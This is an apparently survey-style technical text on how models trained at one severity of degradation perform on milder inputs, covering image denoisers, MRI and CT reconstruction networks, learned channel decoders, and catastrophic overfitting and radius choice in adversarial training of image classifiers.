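Denoisers, medical scan reconstruction networks and radio decoders have to recover the signal itself, whereas a classifier can lose some detail from an image and still choose the right label. If a model that recovers signals treats its input as more damaged than it is, it can smooth out real detail or add artefacts, which are patterns absent from the original. Denoisers trained only on heavy noise often fail this way on lightly noisy images, and some scan networks produce worse images when given more data from a scan. Learned decoders do much better, and training at one fairly noisy level can prepare them for all milder levels.

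### Why a denoiser fitted to heavy noise removes real detail

Gnansambandam and Chan (2020), in *One Size Fits All*, work through the simplest possible denoiser. A true value varies around zero with variance σ_y², noise adds a random amount with variance σ², and the denoiser multiplies the result by a fixed number a. The true value could be the amount by which a pixel in a patch of fine texture is brighter or darker than its surroundings. On average, the squared error is smallest at

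a = σ_y² / (σ_y² + σ²)

and for any a, the average squared error at noise level σ is

error = (1 − a)² σ_y² + a² σ²

The first term is the texture that the denoiser removes, and the second is the noise that it leaves behind.

Suppose the texture has a standard deviation of 10, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and the training noise has a standard deviation of 20. Then a = 100/500 = 0.2, so the denoiser removes 80% of every deviation. That is sensible under heavy noise, where most of the variation is noise, but the denoiser still removes 80% on a lightly noisy image, where most of the variation is real texture. The table gives the average squared error.

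| Denoiser | σ = 0 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 | σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted at σ = 20 | 64 | 65 | 68 | 80 |
| Fitted on clean data (changes nothing) | 0 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| Matched to the test level | 0 | 20 | 50 | 80 |

The heavy-noise denoiser meets the floor standard because its error falls as the noise falls. But the error never drops below 64, the amount caused by the lost texture. A denoiser trained only on clean data would learn to leave the image unchanged, so meeting the gain standard means doing better than that. The heavy-noise denoiser does so only when the noise exceeds about 8.2.

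Adding noise to match the training data, as in the degradation argument, would raise the error at σ = 5 from 65 to 80, so it makes sense only for models that behave badly away from their training noise level. *Plug-and-Play image restoration with Stochastic deNOising REgularization* (2024) does this in a method that restores an image in many small steps, adding fresh noise before each use of the denoiser to keep the input close to the training noise level.

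Noise hides the fine detail in photographs first. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, measured how many independent patterns their denoisers preserved in patches of 40 by 40 pixels. The number fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the noise level, so the networks kept about a tenth as many patterns at σ = 100 as at σ = 10. They also kept most of their heavy-noise patterns under light noise. A denoiser that kept only its heavy-noise patterns would lose about nine-tenths of what it could preserve at σ = 10. These networks adjusted to the noise level, but a denoiser trained only on severe noise has no examples from which to learn that adjustment.

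### Denoisers trained at a single noise level

Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, trained denoisers at one noise level (σ = 10, 25 or 50) and tested them at higher and lower levels. They used DnCNN, a convolutional network, and SwinIR, a transformer. They measured peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 log₁₀(255²/average squared error) on the 0 to 255 scale. A PSNR 3 dB higher means the squared error is about half as large.

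Both networks worked well only near the noise level they were trained on. SwinIR's output quality levelled off once the test noise differed from the training noise, and a SwinIR trained at σ = 25 over-smoothed an image with milder noise (σ = 5).

If a denoiser trained on heavy noise produces output of the same quality on lightly noisy images, it can leave them worse than they were. DnCNN trained at σ = 50 reached a PSNR of 27.2 dB at that noise level on a standard set of 12 images. An image with noise of σ = 10 has a PSNR of 28.1 dB before any processing, so an output that stayed at 27.2 dB would be slightly worse than the input. A DnCNN trained at σ = 10 reaches 34.9 dB. A denoiser that stayed at 27.2 dB would therefore only just meet the floor standard and would fail the other two.

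*FFDNet* (2017) found a similar plateau with a denoiser that takes the noise level as a separate input. With that input fixed, the PSNR stayed about the same when the real noise was lower than the set level and began to fall when it was higher. Setting the level too high therefore loses the benefit of a cleaner image, while setting it too low leaves visible noise. When the level is unknown, the paper recommends erring on the high side because the results generally look better. The resulting over-smoothing may be acceptable in photographs that people only look at, but it is harder to accept in a medical scan, where the lost detail could matter.

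### Networks that rescale with their input

Much of the recent work on this mismatch builds on an idea from Mohan and colleagues. Many denoisers use ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. For any particular noisy image y, the output of such a network has the form

f(y) = A y + b

where b is the combined effect of the constants added in each layer, and A and b both depend on the image. Mohan and colleagues found that b was small within the range of training noise but grew rapidly above it, just as the denoising failed. They removed all the added constants. The resulting "bias-free" network satisfies f(αy) = αf(y) for any positive α, so doubling every pixel value doubles the output. After training on noise from 0 to 10, it still cleaned an image with noise of 90, while an ordinary network with the same design did poorly.

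This experiment trained on milder noise and tested on stronger noise. The training ranges that Mohan and colleagues describe start at zero, so training included every milder level. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026) tested a modern successor in the same direction. Its training noise ran from 0 to about 64, and at σ = 200 it still raised the PSNR from 7.4 to 20.0 dB. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Non-Uniform Noise Reduction in MRI Images* (2025) trained on noise of 0 to 5% and tested on noise of 7 and 9%, where every method performed significantly worse. None of these experiments left mild noise out of the training set.

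Saied and Fleuret did leave it out, and they used a stronger form of rescaling. Their wrapper subtracts the image's average brightness, divides by its standard deviation, runs any denoiser on the result and then reverses the first two steps. The wrapped denoiser f satisfies f(ay + b) = af(y) + b for every positive a and any b, so its output follows changes in both brightness and contrast. The wrapper made DnCNN and SwinIR more stable when the test noise was above or below the training level. It also beat a bias-free network at noise levels below the training level and roughly matched it at higher ones. At the training level, it lowered DnCNN's performance by at most 0.15 dB.

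Moving to lower noise remained harder than moving to higher noise because of the ratio of contrast to noise (SNR). Rescaling an image changes its signal and noise by the same factor, so the SNR stays the same. A nearly flat patch with a standard deviation of 10 under noise of 10 has an SNR of 1, and so does a textured patch with a standard deviation of 50 under noise of 50. After rescaling, the two present similar problems. Training on light noise therefore includes many patches as difficult as those under heavy noise.

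Training on heavy noise does not cover the full range of difficulty found under light noise. The textured patch has an SNR of 25 at σ = 10. At σ = 50, no patch can have an SNR above 6.5, because brightness between 0 and 255 has a standard deviation of at most 127.5. Saied and Fleuret measured the overlap by counting how many test patches fell within the central 95% of training difficulties. Training at σ = 10 covered 88% of patches at σ = 50. Training at σ = 50 covered 87% at σ = 40, 68% at 30, 42% at 20 and 19% at 10. A denoiser trained only on severe noise and used with the wrapper may therefore cope with somewhat milder noise, but much milder noise falls largely outside the range it was trained on.

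In some fields, clean images don't exist and every training example contains instrument noise. *Normalization-equivariant Diffusion Models* (2025) learns to reconstruct images from such noisy and incomplete measurements. Its training loss encourages the same rescaling property, which, according to Saied and Fleuret, lets the denoiser work at noise levels below that of the measurements. This is one of the few uses of strong-to-mild generalisation where the developer has no milder data to add to the training set.

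Rescaling does not work for every type of shift. Mohan and colleagues also tested bias-free networks on images with both noise and blur. In preliminary results, these networks generalised across noise levels at a fixed blur, but they did no better than ordinary networks at unseen blur levels. There is little reason to expect the same benefit for blur, because a sharper photograph is not a rescaled copy of a blurred one.

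### How much of the training set should be mild

If mild data are available, the developer still has to decide how much to use. Gnansambandam and Chan studied this for full-range training with noise from 0 to 100. They first trained a separate DnCNN for each of ten noise ranges to measure the best achievable result. Then they trained one denoiser for all ten, measured how far it fell short in each range, gave more training samples to the ranges with the largest gaps and repeated the process. The table shows PSNR in dB for an equal division of the samples and for the division that makes the gaps roughly equal.

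| Training | Noise 0–10 | Noise 40–50 | Noise 90–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate denoiser for each range | 38.04 | 26.66 | 23.84 |
| One denoiser, 10% of samples per range | 37.24 | 26.58 | 23.84 |
| One denoiser, shares adjusted | 37.86 | 26.53 | 23.70 |
| Adjusted share of samples | 81.3% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

With equal shares, the denoiser matched the separate denoiser under the heaviest noise but had 20% more squared error under the lightest. One likely reason is that heavy noise dominates the training loss. Even the best denoiser has about 26 times as much squared error in the noisiest range as in the cleanest, so a small relative improvement there lowers the loss more. Gnansambandam and Chan add that networks can learn the high-noise cases well from fewer samples. *Enhanced Denoising and Convergent Regularisation Using Tweedie Scaling*, a 2025 paper on image restoration, also assumes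 that denoising is harder to learn at lower noise levels.

After the adjustment, four-fifths of the samples came from the mildest range. Cutting the noisiest range to 0.8% of the samples lowered performance in that range by only 0.14 dB. For noise up to 50, the paper suggests a similar rule of thumb, with 70% of samples from the range 0 to 10 and 2% from the range 40 to 50. For denoising, a developer who skipped mild data to save effort would therefore lose the most useful part of the training data. *A Scalable Training Strategy for Blind Multi-Distribution Noise Removal* (2023) extends the approach to mixtures of several kinds of noise. On experimental data, its adaptive sampling did better than equal sampling at low noise levels and not significantly worse at high ones.

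One network can perform almost as well as a set of matched denoisers because the noise level can usually be estimated from the image itself. In *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (2026), a small network estimated the noise level of single images almost perfectly. According to *A statistical theory for blind denoising* (2026), if the images have a simple enough underlying structure, the noise level of each can be estimated accurately, and the best denoiser for the whole range is nearly the same as the matched one. This result assumes training across the range. Estimating that an image is only lightly noisy is of little use if the network was never trained on such images.

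### Medical scans with more measurements than in training

In MRI and CT, a computer calculates the picture from the scanner's measurements. Taking fewer measurements shortens an MRI scan and reduces the radiation from a CT scan, and a network can learn to fill in the missing information. Having fewer measurements is a stronger shift, so training a network on few measurements and testing it on more is a test of strong-to-mild generalisation.

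In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) ran this test on five published networks that accept a varying number of measurements.

| Network | Trained on | Quality with more measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Ell 50 (CT) | 50 lines, pictures of ellipses | Fell most steeply |
| Med 50 (CT) | 50 lines, medical images | Fell |
| DAGAN (MRI) | 20% of measurements | Fell |
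| MRI-VN (MRI) | 15% of measurements | Stayed about the same |
| Deep MRI (MRI) | 33% of measurements | Rose |

Three of the five networks fail the floor standard because they produced worse output from an easier input. The extra data had not made the reconstruction problem harder, since conventional methods, which look for a simple image that fits the measurements, generally improve with more data.

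A probable cause is that these networks start from a rough reconstruction and learn to correct its errors. A CT image from 50 lines has characteristic streaks, and a network that always removes such streaks may damage the image when extra measurements have already reduced them. Similarly, the classifier that Vasiljevic and colleagues trained only on blurred photographs did worse as the photographs became sharper. Ell 50 and Med 50 have the same architecture, so the difference between their results must come from the training images, and simple ellipses were the worse training data.

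Discarding the extra measurements would restore the original quality. With 100 evenly spaced lines, for example, the operator could use every second one and give the network the 50 it was trained on. This follows the degradation argument and meets the floor standard, but it wastes half the scan. Antun and colleagues conclude instead that each network needs retraining for every sampling pattern and ratio. That could require hundreds of networks for a scanner whose operator can change the settings from one patient to the next. Deep MRI is an exception to their conclusion, so the failure depends on the design or the training data.

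### Decoders trained at one noise level

Mobile phones and satellites protect their messages with error-correcting codes. The sender encodes the message as a longer sequence of bits, the codeword, and the receiver tries to recover the message from a noisy version. The code's rate r is the number of message bits divided by the number of bits sent. Because a program can generate unlimited training examples at any noise level, researchers can choose whichever training signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) works best.

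Gruber, Cammerer and colleagues (2017), in *On Deep Learning-Based Channel Decoding*, introduced a measure for making this choice. They trained small networks at different SNRs, tested each at 20 SNRs from 0 to 5 dB and compared its bit error rate (BER), the share of message bits it got wrong, with that of the best possible decoder:

NVE(ρ_train) = average over ρ_test of BER_network(ρ_train, ρ_test) / BER_best(ρ_test)

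A normalised validation error (NVE) of 1 means that the network performs as well as the best decoder. Training at an intermediate noise level gave the lowest NVE, because training without noise gives a network no errors to correct and almost pure noise hides the structure of the code. For 16-bit codewords carrying 8 message bits, Gruber and colleagues chose to train at 1 dB for polar codes, which have a regular structure, and at 4 dB for random codes. *Performance Evaluation of PAC Decoding with Deep Neural Networks* (2024) applied a version of the same measure to a newer family of codes and found that the best training level also depended on the network used as the decoder.

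Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Communication Algorithms via Deep Learning*, proposed a rule that needs only the test SNR and the rate of the code:

SNR_train = min{SNR_test, 10 log₁₀(2^(2r) − 1)}

The second term is the lowest SNR at which reliable communication at rate r is possible in theory over a channel with Gaussian noise. It is 0 dB for a rate of 1/2 and −2.3 dB for a rate of 1/3, so codes with more redundancy should be trained with more noise. The rule is to train at the test SNR when that is below the threshold, but the best training SNR stays near the threshold for any higher test SNR.

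Kim and colleagues trained a recurrent network to decode a rate-1/2 code at 0 dB, using 12,000 examples with 100 message bits each. The network came close to the best possible decoder at almost every SNR tested, even for messages of 10,000 bits. At the milder levels, training at 0 dB was also more reliable than matched training. Training at 0 dB therefore meets all but the strictest reading of the matching standard, and in practice often exceeds it.

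A decoder learns little from clean training data because the data contain few errors. Each bit is sent as +1 or −1. At 0 dB the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so 15.9% of the received values have the wrong sign, or about 32 of the 200 values sent for a 100-bit message. At 6 dB only 2.3% do, or about 5. Most examples at 6 dB are easy, so a decoder needs many more of them to learn to handle the difficult ones. With unlimited training, data matched to the test noise should work at least as well, so the advantage of noisier data is that the decoder learns faster.

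Too much noise can also push a received signal closer to a different codeword from the one sent. The training label still gives the original message, so the example contradicts the best decision. *Multilevel MIMO Detection with Deep Learning* (2018) found a good compromise at an SNR where this happens in about one example in a hundred. Researchers have chosen similar SNRs for turbo codes, a more powerful family used in mobile networks. *TurboNet* (2019) trains its decoder at 0 dB, and *DeepTurbo* (2019) starts training at 0 dB and finishes at −1.5 dB.

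Training on heavy noise works for decoders but not for denoisers because the best decoding rule barely changes with the noise level, so a decoder can keep the right rule once it has learned it. As with the centroid rule, if all messages are equally likely and the noise is Gaussian, the most probable codeword is the one nearest to the received signal at every noise level. The decoder of Kim and colleagues judges each bit separately, and the best rule for that does depend somewhat on the noise level, but the nearest codeword increasingly determines the result as the noise falls. A denoiser has to change its rule at every noise level. In the simple denoiser, the best multiplier rises from 0.2 to 0.8 as the noise falls from 20 to 5.

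Decoder designers who train on several SNRs at once still have to keep the severe examples from dominating. *Neural Window Decoding of Spatially Coupled LDPC Codes* (2024) notes that equal numbers of samples at each SNR can bias learning towards the noisy end, where the decoder fails more often, so its training batches contain equal numbers of failures at each SNR. Collecting these failures takes many more decoding attempts at the mild noise levels, much as Gnansambandam and Chan's denoiser needed most of its samples from the mildest noise.

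## Adversarial training: models that resist the full perturbation but fail at smaller ones

An attacker can calculate a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice but makes a particular model mislabel it. Unlike noise, blur or rotation, the change is tailored to that model. Adversarial training uses images altered in this way, called adversarial examples, as training data. It sometimes produces a model that classifies most images correctly after a full-sized attack but fails on many of them when the attack is only a quarter as large.

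### One-step and multi-step attacks

Let ℓ(x, y; θ) be the loss of a model with weights θ on an image x with the correct label y. The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ within the perturbation radius ε that raises the loss most, and in the outer part, the developer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Most of the experiments below limit the change to each pixel value separately, so with ε = 8/255, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, no value can change by more than 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

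Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so developers approximate it. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓℓ(x, y; θ))

The gradient ∇ₓℓ describes how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel value. FGSM changes every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear within that radius, no other permitted change would raise it more.

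Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓℓ(xᵗ, y; θ)))

Here Π pulls any value that has moved by more than ε back to the limit. PGD can follow a curved loss and end anywhere within the radius, whereas FGSM always ends at the edge.

### When one-step training collapses

In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter described a failure of one-step training that researchers now call catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against FGSM rises towards 100%, while accuracy against PGD drops to about 0%, often within one epoch (a full pass through the training data). The same thing happens on new images, because the model has overfitted to the attack method rather than to the training images.

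In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at ε = 8/255. The table gives the classifiers' final test accuracy in per cent. AutoAttack is a collection of strong attacks, and the "checked" method is the remedy described below.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Hours |
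|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 84.5 | 95.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| One step, checked at 3 points | 87.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 32.3 | 3.9 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 86.6 | 49.7 | 36.0 | 34.8 | 4.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.4 | 51.5 | 40.5 | 39.4 | 11.1 |

The collapsed model in the first row was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. It misclassified about a tenth of the test images when they were clean but classified them correctly after the FGSM attack.

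### Errors between the image and the full step

Kim, Lee and Lee attribute the collapse to the fixed size of the training perturbation. One-step training uses only the fully perturbed image, so it does not penalise errors on images between that one and the original.

A made-up curve shows how a model can resist the full perturbation but fail at smaller ones. Let k be the fraction of the full step taken, and suppose the model is right whenever the score s(k) = 1 − 6k + 6k² is positive. The score is 1 at both the clean image and the full step, but it is negative between k = 0.21 and k = 0.79. At ε = 8/255, the model therefore fails when the change is between about 1.7/255 and 6.3/255. The gradient at the clean image points toward these errors, but the full step goes past them. A PGD attack with steps of 2/255 reaches k = 0.25 on its first step, where the score is negative.

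Starting from a random point does not solve the problem. The standard version first changes each pixel value by a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255, then takes a step of 10/255 and clips the total change at 8/255. Five-eighths of the values still end up at the limit, and every value ends up at least 2/255 from its original value in the direction of the step, so the training images never come very close to the originals.

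To measure the problem, Kim, Lee and Lee took the images that a model classifies correctly both without an attack and after a full FGSM step. They defined distortion as the share of these images that the model gets wrong somewhere in between:

d = |{x in S : f(x + k·ε·sgn(∇ₓℓ)) ≠ y for some k between 0 and 1}| / |S|

Here f(x) is the predicted label and S is the set of images that pass at both ends. In practice, they tested 100 points along each segment.

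In the one-step run, distortion first appeared at epoch 22, just as PGD accuracy on the training images dropped sharply. It disappeared from about epoch 45 to epoch 72, and PGD accuracy recovered immediately. Then the distortion returned and the model never regained its robustness. Models trained with multi-step attacks had no distortion at any time. The temporary recovery shows that the two measures moved together in both directions, but it doesn't prove that one caused the other.

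Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found the same reversal using FGSM without a random start. Before the collapse at epoch 13, longer steps fooled the model more often. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step and rose with longer steps. Among steps of 20%, 60% and 100%, the 20% step always lowered accuracy the most for the rest of training. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, call this pattern epsilon overfitting. Their collapsed model, trained at 8/255, stayed accurate against an FGSM step of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255.

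If the degree of shift is measured by the length of the FGSM step, these models fail even the floor standard, because they do worse at a milder degree than at the one they were trained on. The nested-set argument still holds, because it concerns every change within the radius. A collapsed model's robust accuracy over that whole set is close to zero at 8/255, and it can't be lower at 2/255. Its FGSM score is high because the attack tests only a single point at the edge. Longer steps fool the model less often, which is a sign that FGSM no longer works as an attack on it.

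### Checking points along the way

The remedy that Kim, Lee and Lee propose adds some of the missing points. For each training image, their method

1. calculates the direction of the one-step attack,
2. divides the full step into c equal parts and runs the model at the end of each part,
3. trains on the nearest point that the model gets wrong, or on the full step if it gets none of them wrong.

If the model already misclassifies the starting image, the method trains on the clean image. On the made-up curve with c = 3, the first point is k = 1/3, where the score is −0.33, so the model would train on that point instead of the full step.

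The extra checks add fairly little computation because they need no further gradients. Using three checks increased training time from 3.2 to 3.9 hours. The model had no distortion through the end of training and kept 33.9% accuracy against PGD, compared with 40.5% for a model trained with seven PGD steps. The method also prevented collapse on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, but accuracy against PGD was 7.8%, compared with 10.3% for two-step PGD training.

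This method starts with small perturbations and uses larger ones as the model improves, so the benefit might come simply from the gradual increase. Kim, Lee and Lee tested this by using ordinary one-step training and giving every image the method's average perturbation size for that epoch. That model still collapsed, so the size has to suit each image.

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*. They sorted the training images by gradient size and found that the loss became distorted first for the images with the largest gradients, peaking in the middle of the permitted perturbation range. Their method gives those images smaller steps and the others larger ones. It avoided collapse with an average step of 10.8/255, larger than the 8/255 used in the fixed-step comparison. Large perturbations are therefore not harmful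 in themselves if images with larger gradients get smaller steps.

### Collapse without a gap

Errors along the attack direction do not explain every collapse in robustness. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli followed one FGSM run batch by batch, PGD accuracy reached zero before short steps became more damaging than long ones. In between, accuracy rose at 20%, 60% and 100% of the step because the whole attack direction had become harmless, but the model was still vulnerable to PGD in other directions. Kim, Lee and Lee saw distortion rise as robustness fell, so the order of events may depend on the training method.

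Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the decision boundary and moves each image just past it. The step size varies from image to image, but training still collapsed, though more slowly. Longer steps remained more damaging than shorter ones, but the attack's own steps shrank until they no longer worked. Varying the step size therefore does not prevent collapse if the attack's distance estimate is wrong.

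Collapse also depends on the perturbation radius. In the same experiments, plain FGSM training collapsed only at radii above 5/255, and FGSM with a random start only above 8/255. Similarly, training on low-light photographs did harm only when the training shift was too severe.

A weaker version of the problem may exist in models that have not collapsed. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) measured how hard it is to find a successful attack. Their measure, adversarial sparsity, is how far a search must widen around a random direction before an attack succeeds, so higher sparsity means successful attacks are rarer. They used a radius of 0.5 in straight-line distance between images. On CIFAR-10, sparsity generally fell as the radius grew, but for an adversarially trained network it had a local peak at the training radius, so successful attacks were slightly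 easier to find just inside that radius. Olivier and Raj suggest that, for some images, training removes successful attacks at the edge of the ball but not those inside it.

The effect is small, and part of it may arise because sparsity is averaged only over images on which some attack succeeds, and that set changes with the radius. Sparsity also counts only attacks of exactly the stated size and does not measure accuracy, so it can't show that the model fails the floor standard.

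### The model can weaken its own training attack

FGSM calculates its perturbation from the model, so changing the weights also changes the attack. Training can therefore lower the loss either by making the model more robust or by making the one-step attack less effective. With random noise, training can lower the loss only by making the model more robust, because noise of a given strength, such as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, stays equally strong whatever the weights are.

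Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded this change in a plain FGSM run. Within 100 batches, accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 when they are identical, fell from 0.82 to 0. The training attack had stopped working, so the model was in effect training on clean images, which explains why its clean accuracy improved.

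The attack can even make an image easier for the model to classify. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate the gradient, so the perturbation may contain information about that label. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the perturbation to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a particular label. They argue that a collapsed model identifies the class partly from the perturbation. In one of their runs at ε = 16/255, the final model scored 76.6% against FGSM and 0% against PGD. Their account would explain why some images in Kim, Lee and Lee's experiment became easier to classify after the attack.

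Once this starts, it can accelerate quickly. Before the collapse, Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, found a few training images on which the attack lowered the loss instead of raising it. Training on these images distorted the model further, which produced more of them, and robustness fell from its peak to nearly zero within 18 weight updates. Leaving them out of training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

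Catastrophic overfitting is therefore weak evidence about training on severe fog, noise or blur. After the collapse, the training data are no longer severe for the model, whereas the density of fog does not depend on the model. The rotated digits are better evidence that training at the ends of a range can leave errors in the middle, because the rotation angle also does not depend on the model.

### Newer explanations and remedies

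Recent explanations of the collapse address different parts of the same process. *SORA* attributes it to perturbations that vary too little and have a fixed, fairly large size. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed model loses almost all of the features that several classes share. Pan's explanation concerns the weights. Moving from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69 to 77% of the model's accuracy against PGD, so the loss put almost no pressure on the weights to move back.

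Several remedies try to keep the one-step attack accurate. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) penalises the difference between the actual loss after the attack and the loss that the gradient predicts. On the made-up curve, the gradient predicts a score of −5 at the full step but the actual score is 1, and penalising such differences discourages the curve from bending back. Li and Yu's model reached 49.6% accuracy against PGD, while plain FGSM training ended at 0%. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the norm used to build the attack and prevents collapse at 8/255 without adding noise.

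Teymourian and colleagues vary the perturbation instead. Their method draws a separate random step between zero and a maximum for each pixel value, and lowers the maximum when the loss becomes more curved. This exposes the model to smaller changes as well as full-sized ones, much like full-range training. The method consistently avoided collapse with the same settings across datasets and networks.

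Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy against PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 percentage points below its best level, and leaves the attack unchanged. The underlying training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without resets, but in none of four runs with them. Average accuracy against AutoAttack in those four runs was 50.5%. Four runs are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate, and the reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average weights also drift.

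Preventing collapse does not guarantee strong robustness at the full radius. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than 20 methods using the same networks and training settings. On CIFAR-10, the checkpoint method of Kim, Lee and Lee had a high clean accuracy of 84.8% but scored only 38.3% against AutoAttack, probably because it trains on the smallest change that causes an error, which is often well below the full radius. The best one-step methods scored about 50%, close to the 50.5% of PGD training with averaged weights, which took more than twice as long. Plain FGSM training scored 37.3%, nearly as high as the checkpoint method, but only because the benchmark tests each run's best saved model and so leaves out any later collapse.

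Developers also need to detect a collapse during training. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient used to build the attack with the gradient at the attacked image. One-step training already computes both. In one FGSM run, the two gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before the accuracies against FGSM and PGD visibly separated. A short PGD attack is a poor way to detect collapse. In Pan's experiments, accuracy against three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during the collapse, while a ten-step attack broke the same model.

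## Adversarial training: what a larger training radius does to robustness at a smaller one

Multi-step attacks such as PGD search the allowed perturbations far more thoroughly than the one-step attacks that lead to catastrophic overfitting. *CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) points out that if adversarial training could always bring the robust error close to zero, developers should always train at a large radius, because the model would then also be robust at every smaller radius. But it argues that, in practice, using a large radius for every image often does harm.

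Models that have not collapsed score higher at smaller radii. Teymourian and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and attacked it with PGD at other radii. Its robust accuracy was 30.3% at 13/255, 45.9% at 9/255, 63.1% at 5/255 and 70.5% at 3/255, so it meets the floor standard. On clean images (radius 0) it scored 79.4%, while a network trained without attacks scored 92.9% on clean images and 0% at 8/255. The adversarially trained model therefore meets the gain standard at 8/255 but not at 0, and the crossover is somewhere between them.

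In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) introduced N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds strong random noise to each image before the attack. When they trained and tested at the same radius, accuracy against AutoAttack was 79.0% at 2/255 and 66.1% at 4/255, which suggests about 72% or 73% at 3/255. Teymourian and colleagues trained with the same method at 8/255 and measured 69.1% at 3/255, against a weaker attack. By this rough comparison, training at 8/255 instead of 3/255 probably lowers accuracy at 3/255 by at least three points, though the two groups' training runs differed slightly.

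### Images closer to the boundary than the radius

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classes of points that a straight line can separate with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training at ε = 1 found nearly the best line. Training at ε = 4 found a much worse one. No line can separate these classes with a margin of 4, so training protected some points at the expense of others.

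A made-up example on a number line shows how this happens. There are 100 minus examples at 0, 20 plus examples at 3.5 and 80 plus examples at 10. A boundary at 1.75 classifies everything correctly, and no attack smaller than 1.75 changes that. An attacker with ε = 4 can push all the minus examples and the 20 nearer plus examples across it, so 60% of the 200 examples are misclassified. Moving the boundary to 5 protects the minus examples and the 80 distant plus examples, so the robust error at ε = 4 falls to 10%.

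Training at ε = 4 therefore puts the boundary at 5, which misclassifies the 20 nearer plus examples even without an attack. At ε = 1, the error with this boundary is still 10%, while the boundary at 1.75 makes no errors. The model meets the floor standard and fails the other two. The boundary at 5 is better than the one at 1.75 against the stronger attacker, so these failures are not due to a fault in the attack or in the search for the best weights.

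Cheng and colleagues also object to the training labels. If an attack moves an image exactly onto the boundary between two classes, a good model should give each class a probability of 50%. Standard adversarial training still labels the image as 100% the original class, and this mismatch affects more images when the radius is larger.

### A wider gap between training and test accuracy

Some networks can fit the whole training set at a large radius without sacrificing any images, but Cheng and colleagues found that the harm remains. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at three radii and tested every network at ε = 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.6/255).

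| Training radius | Robust accuracy on training images | Robust accuracy on test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 69.79% | 30.2 points |
| 0.02 | 99.99% | 69.06% | 30.9 points |
| 0.03 | 99.16% | 66.04% | 33.1 points |

The network trained at 0.03 still resists the weaker attack on more than 99% of its training images. Most of its loss appears only on new images, so it has overfitted more than the others. Cheng and colleagues connect this to a theoretical lower bound on the complexity of adversarially trained models, meaning roughly how easily they can fit random labels. The bound rises with the radius, and more complex models need more data to generalise well.

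The loss of 0.7 points when the training radius rose from 0.01 to 0.02 is small enough to be chance. Tripling the radius led to a loss of 3.75 points, which is less likely to be chance. However, all three networks had memorised their training images almost perfectly, so stopping training earlier might produce a different pattern.

### Tests at a fixed radius of 8/255

Most other experiments fix the test radius at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and raise the training radius above it. De Jorge and colleagues did this for eight one-step methods. In *Subspace Adversarial Training*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2021) did it for their own method, which records how the weights move early in training and then lets them vary only along 80 directions taken from that record. Both groups used the same type of small ResNet and a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with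 clean accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace training | 48.2 (82.4) | 50.4 (80.7) | 51.5 (78.6) |
| GradAlign | 48.1 (81.9) | 50.6 (73.3) | 46.7 (61.3) |
| N-FGSM | 48.1 (80.6) | 50.2 (71.5) | 46.5 (63.2) |
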